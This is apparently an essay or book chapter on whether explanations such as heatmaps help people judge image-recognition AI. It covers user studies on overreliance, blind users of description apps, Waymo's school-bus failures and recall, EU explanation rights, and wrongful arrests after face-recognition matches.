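Overreliance can be severe even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the drop may come from losing useful help rather than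 from being misled.

An explanation can raise reliance and still make decisions worse. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed people photographs of dogs with the breed that a network had named and its confidence, and asked whether the breed was right. One group also saw a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the small part of an image that gives the highest confidence. For unaltered photographs, half of which the network had labelled correctly, the results per 100 outputs of each kind were:

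| Network's output | Accepted, no heatmap | Rejected, no heatmap | Accepted, with heatmap | Rejected, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 75 | 25 | 79 | 21 |
| Wrong | 58 | 42 | 68 | 32 |

People with the heatmap accepted 73% of outputs, compared with 67% without it. But most of the additional acceptances were mistakes, and the share of good decisions fell slightly, from 58% to 56%. Including dog photographs altered to fool the network widened this difference to five percentage points, which was statistically significant.

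The effect also depends on how often the system is right. If p is the share of outputs that are right, a the share of right outputs that people accept, and b the share of wrong outputs that they accept, then

share of good decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

The heatmap raised the share of right outputs that people accepted by about 4 points and the share of wrong outputs they accepted by about 9. If these effects stayed the same, the heatmap would do more harm than good unless the system was right more than about 70% of the time. In a system that is right 90% of the time, the share of good decisions would rise by between two and three points because people would accept more outputs, even though they would be worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If accepting a wrong output is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, the system has to be right more than 92% of the time before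 the heatmap does any good.

When a study reports only overall accuracy, users who accept more of the system's outputs can appear to be judging them better. To measure appropriate trust, researchers have to include wrong outputs and report the results for them separately.

### Choosing between two networks

Selvaraju and colleagues tested trust in two networks, VGG-16 and the older, less accurate AlexNet, using only photographs that both had labelled correctly. Fifty-four workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw the label and a visualization from each network. They rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, where 0 meant equally reliable and +1 meant that VGG-16 was slightly more reliable.

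The mean rating was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with Guided Backprop. The workers could therefore pick out the more accurate network even though both had given the same answers. Such explanations could help a hospital choose between two products.

However, the study did not test whether people can tell a correct prediction from an incorrect one. Someone who has learned to prefer VGG-16 may also accept its mistakes.

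Some of VGG-16's advantage with the workers may also have come from its design rather than from what it had learned. Both visualization methods later failed Adebayo and colleagues' tests with randomized weights, so the design might produce better-looking pictures even without training. An untrained VGG-16 would have been a useful control.

In a related test, 43 workers looked at a visualization for one object in a photograph and tried to name it. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% of the time with Guided Backprop. Many people thus failed at the more basic task of working out which label the visualization was supposed to support.

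### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested two kinds of heatmap and two models that explain a label by matching parts of a photograph to patches from training photographs. Its 19 studies involved 950 online workers. Most of the studies used photographs of birds, because few people can identify 200 species unaided, and the researchers hid the species' names. In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right.

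| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (heatmap) | 72% | 67% |
| BagNet (heatmap) | 76% | 58% |
| ProtoPNet (matched patches) | 73% | 54% |
| ProtoTree (matched patches) | 66% | 63% |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions, but the first task can't establish this because it had no group without explanations. Some participants may have been inclined to say yes anyway. The small gaps between the columns are better evidence, because they show how little the explanations helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

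The second task removed the temptation to say yes by asking participants to pick the correct one of four possible predictions for the same photograph, each shown with its explanation. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71% of the time when the network had been right, but only 26% of the time when it had been wrong, about the same as guessing. In those wrong cases, 54% could still tell which prediction the network had chosen. The heatmaps apparently helped participants identify the network's choice, which users normally know from the label anyway, but did little to help them judge whether it was correct.

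*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague ideas and hid the scores that the patch-matching models use, so participants did not see how those models reach a label. The objection weakens the results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree but barely affects those for Grad-CAM.

Participants still wanted explanations. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if its accuracy was 6.2% higher for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, or 10.9% higher for a high-risk task such as driving. People who act on this preference could choose a less accurate driving system because it offers explanations, even though those explanations don't help them catch its errors.

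Heatmaps did better in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with everyday objects. The researchers estimated that, on ordinary ImageNet photographs, a program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence would make the right decision 80.8% of the time. People who saw the label and the confidence would be right 84.8% of the time, and people who also saw a heatmap would be right up to 88.8% of the time.

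One of the three heatmaps in the experiment came from a program unrelated to the classifier, which marks the most prominent object in any picture. People who saw this heatmap also beat the automatic threshold by about six points or more. Over the whole ImageNet test, the researchers found no significant difference between it and the two heatmaps that explained the classifier. The benefit may therefore have come from drawing people's attention to the object rather than from showing them how the network classified it.

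Another group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that most resembled the new image. This group was right 76.1% of the time on a mix of easy, hard and deliberately altered ImageNet pictures, compared with 72.4% for people who saw only the network's confidence and 72.6% for those with Grad-CAM. In one example, the network had labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet". The photographs of real lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so the user could see the mistake without knowing anything about the network.

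This works only if the user can see the relevant difference. Many dog breeds look alike, and people who were shown similar dogs accepted 67% of the wrong labels, while those who weren't accepted 58%. On ordinary dog photographs, people with confidence scores or heatmaps did worse than the automatic threshold, which would have been right 81.1% of the time. Most of them knew too little about dogs to improve on its decisions.

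### Clinicians with a biased model

Clinicians might notice when a network uses the wrong part of an X-ray, because they know more about lungs than online workers know about birds. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomized study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each received descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

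The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI. They then assessed six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions.

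Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study therefore doesn't rule out an effect. But even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI. The biased predictions mainly reduced specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have.

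The study took place online, and its participants were young (median age 34) and not radiologists, who might have understood the heatmaps better. The result is still discouraging, because the researchers had chosen heatmaps whose faults they considered obvious. To use such a heatmap, a clinician has to know that it marks what influenced the model, notice that the marked area is irrelevant to the disease, and then discount the prediction. The heatmap doesn't show that the model is responding to the patient's age.

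### Results since 2025

Newer studies have had mixed results. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count weights weak and strong studies equally, and weak ones are common. Only eight (15.7%) of the studies in a 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, had a low risk of bias.

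One of those eight tested 35 neurosurgeons on 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians who diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces found the AI and its explanations useful, but their overall performance hardly changed.

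In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations helped dermatologists diagnose melanoma. Among the 76 participants, the average of sensitivity and specificity rose from 79.9% with AI predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. This measure gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, so dermatologists could not have raised it just by calling more moles dangerous. But only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

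Two other positive results are harder to interpret. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without heatmaps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, but they may have benefited from seeing each image twice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct (p = 1 in the earlier formula), so anything that made clinicians agree with it more often would have looked like an improvement.

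Some studies do find that explanations make people more selective about trusting AI. The 2025 review includes two in which explanations of wrong advice appropriately lowered clinicians' trust in the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment in which explanations improved clinicians' overall decisions when the recommendations included both right and wrong ones. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, which used written radiology reports, found that some people who had been wrong switched to the right answer after seeing the explanation for a wrong AI prediction, perhaps because it made them think again.

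People's opinions of explanations are a poor guide to these effects. A radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said the heatmap "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw". That confidence is useful only if it is lower when the AI is wrong. But surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* rated heatmaps the least effective of the techniques they saw, and one complained that a heatmap does not indicate whether the system is confident.

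Explanations in words may be more persuasive than heatmaps. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier research found that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. The paper proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, which would reduce underreliance without adding as much overreliance as always showing them. But the system has to estimate the user's trust, and low trust may be justified if the system is wrong.

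*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple sketch instead of a heatmap to show the features that matter for the label, such as the raised eyebrows in a surprised face. People interpreted the sketches faster than heatmaps, and sketches of skin lesions helped lay people with diagnosis. But the method adjusts each sketch partly to match the network's predicted label. If that label is wrong, the user gets a sketch drawn partly to fit the mistake, and interpreting it quickly could do harm.

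More detail can also reduce trust. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, tested a program that rates the mood of a text and can highlight how it interprets each word. The highlighting helped people who had been puzzled by the program, but made those who already thought they understood it less confident, because they fixated on words it had misread. The program's ratings were off by 16 points on average on a 100-point scale, so some loss of confidence was reasonable. But a program can misread a word and still rate the text correctly, and a user who rejects a correct rating because of that word trusts the program too little.

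### Blind users of image-description tools

Blind people who use apps such as Seeing AI, Lookout and TapTapSee can't check a doubtful label by looking at the picture, as a sighted person could. Choudhury (2026), in *The Perceptual Gap*, points out that a heatmap is useless to them because it marks parts of an image they can't see. Existing apps tend to offer a confidence percentage instead. In earlier interviews, blind users complained that they had only this number, and that getting more information from an app took a lot of time or effort.

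Lookout and TapTapSee have each had more than 500,000 downloads on Android phones. Most such apps are proprietary, so outside experts can't examine the models on users' behalf.

Researchers have paid the problem little attention. Choudhury searched four major publication venues for work on accessibility and found 1,092 papers that mentioned AI or related techniques. Of these, 147 used a term such as "explainable", and only five were relevant. Choudhury knew of five more from elsewhere. The search left out broader terms such as "trust" and "uncertainty", so it may have missed some work.

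Verbal descriptions are more accessible than heatmaps because a phone can read them aloud or send them to a braille display. But a blind user can check only parts of them. If an app describes a blue ceramic mug on a table in front of a window, the user can feel the mug and the table, but not the colour. They know where the window is at home, but may not in an unfamiliar building. Choudhury suggests that developers find out which details users can verify and build models that provide those details.

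A correct detail is weak evidence that the rest of the description is correct, since an app that recognizes a milk carton may still misread its expiry date. People also tend to need an app most for details they can't check by touch, sound or smell.

Mirages, or descriptions of images that a model never received, are an especially serious danger here. A blind user whose finger covers the lens, or whose upload fails, might get a fluent description and have no reason to doubt it.

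The user can still test the app by covering the lens and asking the same question, to see whether it answers without a picture. They can also take another photograph from a different angle or try a second app. ImageExplorer, a research tool that Choudhury describes, breaks a picture into parts so that the user can ask about each one and look for contradictions. But agreement between apps is weak evidence that they are right, because different models often fail for the same reason, as the tests in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* showed.

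No explanation of a particular answer can replace access to the scene, but a blind user can have evidence gathered in advance, such as how often the app misreads expiry dates in photographs like theirs.

### Tested reliability instead of explanation

Some philosophers think that evidence of this kind is enough for everyone. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. Doctors have also adopted treatments that had convincing explanations but turned out not to work. London concluded that careful tests of an opaque diagnostic system's accuracy matter more than an account of its reasoning.

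Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma developed a similar view in 2021 called computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing a system's output if the system is reliably correct. Evidence of reliability includes validation tests, checks that small changes don't significantly change the results, expert knowledge and a record of past successes and failures. Users would still need such evidence if a second algorithm explained the output, because they would then have to decide whether to trust the second algorithm. They add that a justified belief in the output doesn't always justify acting on it. A doctor, for example, also has to consider what the patient wants.

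The user experiments support this position. Heatmaps seldom helped people reject wrong outputs. A fixed confidence threshold, chosen on labelled images, beat most groups of people at judging dog breeds. Systems that abstain when their confidence is low use the same kind of evidence.

Critics reply that average reliability doesn't guarantee reliability in new conditions. Aspirin is the same in every hospital, but an image classifier may be used with a new scanner or a different mix of patients. *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, warns that results from skewed training data don't reliably extend to other populations. *Mask of Truth* adds that models that rely on shortcuts perform poorly on data from elsewhere, and that the shortcuts lead researchers to overestimate what the models can do.

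*Artificial intelligence for the detection of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest CT* reports accuracy of only 53% to 60% for its models on 15 patients from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The sample is so small that a model with 9 right answers out of 15 could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 32% to 84%. The result is a reason for caution, but that hospital's doctors can't use it to judge how far to trust the models.

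Small samples also make it hard to apply an average to a single case. Suppose a fracture detector is right on 95% of all scans, 97% of scans of people under 60, and 80% of scans with a metal implant. A 45-year-old with an implant belongs to all three groups. The most relevant figure would come from people under 60 with implants, but the developer may have tested only a dozen of them, since narrower groups contain fewer cases.

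A defender of reliability can answer that both objections call for better testing, not explanations. *An Exploratory Study*, which tested AI on urology images, recommends validating a system in its intended population, testing subgroups chosen in advance, and monitoring the system after deployment. A warning for unfamiliar images would also help with the individual case, if it worked. In the Michigan study, heatmaps gave clinicians information about the individual case but did not stop the biased models from misleading them.

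This answer is convincing for explanations like those heatmaps, but it goes too far if it excludes all explanations. Explanations can help developers decide which subgroups to test. For example, a developer who discovers that a network uses bone density has a reason to test older patients separately. The most promising explanations for users give them evidence about the scene that they can check themselves, like the photographs of lorikeets.

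Blind users have to depend more on testing, and the test images have to resemble their own. Disabled people helped gather the data for VizWiz, a collection of photographs that Choudhury discusses. But sighted people wrote the labels and captions, so a model can score well on it and still leave out what a blind person wanted to know.

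## Transparency for accountability

Testing a perception system in advance helps people decide whether to use it. Anyone it has already harmed needs to know who is responsible, and needs a way to make that person or organisation put things right. A neural network can't pay damages or change a policy, so the people who built it, deployed it or acted on its output have to answer for the harm.

### Who answers to whom

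The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum also needs a standard to judge by. If a driverless car passes a stopped school bus, the actor is the company that operates the car, the forum may be a regulator or a court, and the standard is the state's traffic law. The consequences range from a fine to the loss of a permit.

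An account of the network's output is only a small part of what the forum needs. Suppose the company shows, correctly, that the car drove on because a network gave the bus's stop sign a low score. The regulator still can't tell whether the company knew about this weakness, whether the car was running the version the company had tested, or whether the same thing happened in another city last week. To find out, it needs:

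- a record of the event, with the sensor data, the system's outputs and any human instructions
- a version history that identifies the software in use and what had changed since the previous release
- the company's tests, complaints and decisions, with their dates
- outside access, so that the company isn't the only source on its own conduct

A software version history matters because a company can replace the software in its whole fleet within days. An engineer who examines a car a month after an incident may be examining different software. If the company hasn't kept the old version, nobody can test a proposed cause by rerunning the incident with one factor changed.

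### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended the stop sign on its side. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, learned of the incident from the news and opened an investigation in October. NHTSA's opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), rates the likelihood of earlier incidents as high, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

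The school district in Austin, Texas, then reviewed video from its own bus cameras. Its drivers had reported nothing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By late November the district had documented 19 violations. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) cited that figure and asked whether the company had a fix and would file a recall. The district said a student was still crossing the road during one violation, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

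Companies have to report certain crashes of automated cars. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company told NHTSA that the child had minor injuries. But companies may not have to report when a car passes a bus without hitting anyone. The Austin incidents became known because the school district had its own cameras.

In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for much more than an account of the model. For each incident, Waymo had to provide the exact software version, video covering at least 30 seconds before and after the violation, and a recording of any help from remote staff. It also had to reconstruct the car's planned path and the paths the system had predicted for other road users. Waymo had to explain each decision briefly and, wherever the video didn't make the behaviour clear, add further views of the system's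 perception and planning. The request also asked for every relevant design change since March 2020 and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Failure to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

### What the recall report explains

Waymo filed its own account on 10 December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). This recall did not bring any cars into a garage. It was a formal notice of a safety defect, and Waymo had already updated the software in all 3,067 cars. Waymo described the cause as follows:

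1. The driving system has features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses.
2. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do.
3. After the change, the system sometimes judged that a car yielding to a school bus was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
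4. The car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The repair, which Waymo installed between 5 and 17 November, makes the system give priority to staying still for the bus.

This account has several features that a good explanation of a failure needs. It contrasts what the car did with what it should have done, identifies a change that made the difference, and can be tested, because the behaviour should stop once the new priority is in place. It does this without describing the inside of any network. As in the Tempe crash, the fault lay partly in how the rest of the system used a prediction.

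The report doesn't explain why the new prediction method produced the wrong judgment or why Waymo's pre-release tests missed the problem. It says the system "reasoned that it should proceed", which makes a calculation sound like a person's deliberation and doesn't identify the quantity that went wrong.

The account also doesn't fit every incident, because it covers only cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus and then set off again. In some of the Austin videos described in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, the car drove past the bus's first stop arm, halted beside the bus, and then passed the second. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six cases in that city since May, and the August release can't have caused any that happened before it.

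Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, while the Austin and Atlanta districts had by then documented a total of at least 25 incidents. Some of the remaining incidents may not have led to a citation, and others may have had a different cause. An outsider would need a list of incidents with software versions to tell which incidents the defect caused.

### A wrong answer from a person

NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what happened when an empty Waymo car came towards a school bus picking up children in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026, after the repair. The car was the first vehicle to stop. Three others passed the bus, and the car sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, a prompt asking whether this was "a school bus with active signals". Another vehicle passed. The worker replied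 "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. A vehicle behind it followed, so six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash.

Here the system referred the question to a worker, who answered it wrongly. A perfect account of the network might explain why the referral was needed, but the decisive error was the worker's answer. An investigator has to know what the worker could see, how clear the video was, how long it took to arrive, how many other cars the worker was handling, and what training and instructions Waymo had given. The investigator also has to know why a single "No" overrode a stop arm in plain view.

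The prompt also raises a doubt about the recall report. The report attributes the failure to a judgment about impeding the bus, but the question in the prompt was whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, by the safety researcher Koopman, quotes a Waymo statement that the company had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". The question and the statement suggest that recognising the lights may have been a separate difficulty. They don't prove it, since a system may request confirmation of something it has already recognised, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

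Waymo designed the prompt, hired or contracted the remote staff and decided how much weight to give their answers, though it would be easy to blame the worker, as it was with the operator in Tempe. NHTSA had already asked the company in December for the criteria remote staff use to decide that a car may pass a bus.

### Whether the repair worked

In December 2025, Waymo's chief safety officer said the company's November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, KSAT reported. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered the fixes sufficient and declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service.

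The district disagreed. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a memo in which the district's lawyer counted five violations after Waymo's letter of 5 November announcing the updates. Some cars didn't get the new software until 17 November, so that count is weaker evidence than it looks. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two of its cars, and two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total was 24. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* put the number since the update at four or more.

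On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether their repair was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reported that the regulator also wants to establish what caused the later incidents.

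If the later incidents resemble the earlier ones, either the repair didn't fully remove the cause or the report had named only one of several causes. But the repair may have helped even if most of the incidents came after it. Suppose there were 30 incidents in the two months before the repair and 40 in the next eight months of school. Then 57% of the incidents came after the repair, although the number per month fell from 15 to 5. To judge the repair, one needs the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after. NHTSA had asked for data on the encounters a year earlier.

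Waymo's reply has the same weakness. A citation requires someone to record the violation, identify the car and send a ticket. Waymo says the first known event caused by the defect led to no citation, and that it found the event through its own monitoring. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run. In a city where every school bus has cameras, a lack of citations is still some evidence of improvement, but elsewhere it may only mean that nobody was recording.

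Comparisons with human drivers need the same figures. People were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January, and Austin's cameras catch more than 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo may well be safer per encounter, but a low average would not answer Koopman's complaint that the company chose to carry on after dozens of incidents and at least two failed fixes.

A regulator can also act before anyone has explained a failure. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several had entered a construction zone. The state's motor vehicle department called the repeated entries an immediate threat to public safety, and Waymo suspended commercial freeway trips in all its markets (*Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти*, in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега, 2026).

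### Rights to an explanation in EU law

NHTSA can demand documents from Waymo, but a parent in Austin can't. European Union law gives some rights directly to the people affected.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If a company is allowed to make such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. The article doesn't mention an explanation; that word appears only in a recital, part of the law's non-binding preamble. But Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and lawyers argued for years about what this meant.

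In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

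For the insurance client whose premium doubled after a tool graded the roof from an aerial photograph, a useful answer in the court's sense would be "If the dark patch by the chimney had not counted as damage, your premium would have stayed the same." To give that answer honestly, the insurer would have to edit the patch out of the photograph and rerun the tool, because a heatmap over the chimney wouldn't establish it. The insurer can't necessarily avoid the duty by hiring another firm to grade the roof. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies on it heavily.

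The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk:

- Article 12 requires that the system can automatically log events. For remote face recognition, the log has to include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.
- Article 13 requires instructions that let the organisation using the system interpret its output, with information on accuracy and on the conditions in which it may fail.
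- Article 14 requires human oversight. For remote face recognition, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.
- Article 86 gives an affected person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements.

Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help. It does not require an explanation of how the network works internally. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation that used the system, which may know little about the network's internal workings.

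### Which perception systems the rules reach

Articles 12 to 14 were due to apply to many high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, they now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for products that fall under certain other EU safety laws. Annex III systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

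The effect on perception systems is uneven:

| Perception system | Articles 12 to 14 of the AI Act | Explanation under Article 86 | Explanation under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police face recognition | From December 2027, or by August 2030 if already in use | Yes, with possible exceptions | No, a separate directive covers police |
| Cameras that look for cheating in exams | From December 2027 | Yes | Rarely, if a teacher decides |
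| Software that reads X-rays | Mostly from August 2028 | No | Rarely, if a doctor decides |
| Roof grading for home insurance | No | No | Yes, if the grade largely sets the premium |
| Driverless cars | Only through future vehicle rules | No | Doubtful |

The roof tool isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses because the insurance entry covers only life and health policies. The Act now applies to machinery mainly through other laws, as it does to cars, so fewer of its duties will apply to a factory robot's camera.

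It is less clear whether Article 86 is delayed too. Neither Orrick nor AKOS lists it among the postponed provisions, and it is in a different chapter from the duties on high-risk systems. Read on its own, it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems in Annex III, and the rules that make a system high-risk are part of the framework that was delayed. If someone asks for an explanation before December 2027, the deployer will probably argue that the right does not apply yet.

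For someone hit by a driverless car, evidence may be more useful than a right to an explanation. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. This puts pressure on companies to keep and produce records even where the AI Act imposes no requirements on them.

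### Arrests after a face-recognition match

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours, though he had nothing to do with the theft. An examiner had run a blurry frame from the shop's video through a face-recognition search, and the results included a photograph from Williams's expired driving licence.

A face-recognition network turns each face into a list of numbers. It compares the list for the suspect with those in a database and ranks the closest. Even a low error rate yields many false matches in a large database:

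expected false matches = number of people searched × chance of a false match per comparison

If that chance is one in a million, a search of 49 million people, about the number of photographs in the database Michigan used, will return 49 innocent people on average, even if the thief isn't in the database. In 2019, the US standards institute NIST found that many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones when comparing pairs of photographs. Most of the people police are known to have wrongly arrested after a match are Black, including Williams.

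The search returned 243 photographs, and Williams's was ninth on the list. The examiner picked him as the best lead. Detectives then showed his photograph in a line-up to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft, and she chose him.

An explanation of the network's reasons would have helped Williams very little. He was on the list because the numbers the network computed for his face were close to those for the face in the video. A heatmap might have marked the eyes or jaw, and would have made the match look more convincing. The EU court suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result, but that doesn't help much either, since Williams can't change his face. It would be more useful to test changes to the picture from the shop. If Williams had dropped off the list when the picture was made slightly brighter, that would have shown the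 match was fragile.

Simpler facts undermine the arrest. The frame was poor, the search ranked eight other people above the person arrested, and the line-up relied on someone who had seen only the same video. A line-up is a weak check after any face search, because the search has already selected people who look like the person in the video. For the same reason, the two reviewers required by the AI Act may make the same mistake if they compare the same blurry frame with the same photograph.

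By January 2025, *The Washington Post* had documented at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face-recognition matches. Police could probably have ruled out most of the eight beforehand with basic steps such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos. At least two later cases bring the count to ten:

- New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025, although he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described.
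- Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent more than five months of 2025 in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, until her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time.

The real number is probably higher, because police often don't tell defendants that a face search led to them. A defence lawyer who doesn't know about the search doesn't know to ask about the picture, the list or the error rate. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a defendant was entitled to information about the search, including the software's error rates, the original picture and any edits to it.

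An explanation of the model is still needed when a vendor's software keeps producing false matches for one group or in one kind of lighting. Outside experts may need to run the software themselves to find the cause. But this is work for the vendor and its regulator over many searches, and a person in a cell can't wait for it. The terms of Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams didn't require the network to be interpretable. The city paid $300,000, agreed that police may not arrest anyone on a face-recognition result alone or on a line-up that follows directly from one, and promised to audit its cases back to 2017.

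### Trade secrets and self-serving accounts

Companies often respond to requests for records by citing trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court rejected a rule that would generally deny people access to information if disclosing it might reveal a trade secret. Instead, the company must give the disputed material to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides what the person may see. NHTSA similarly lets Waymo submit a full version of its answers for the agency and a public version with the confidential parts removed.

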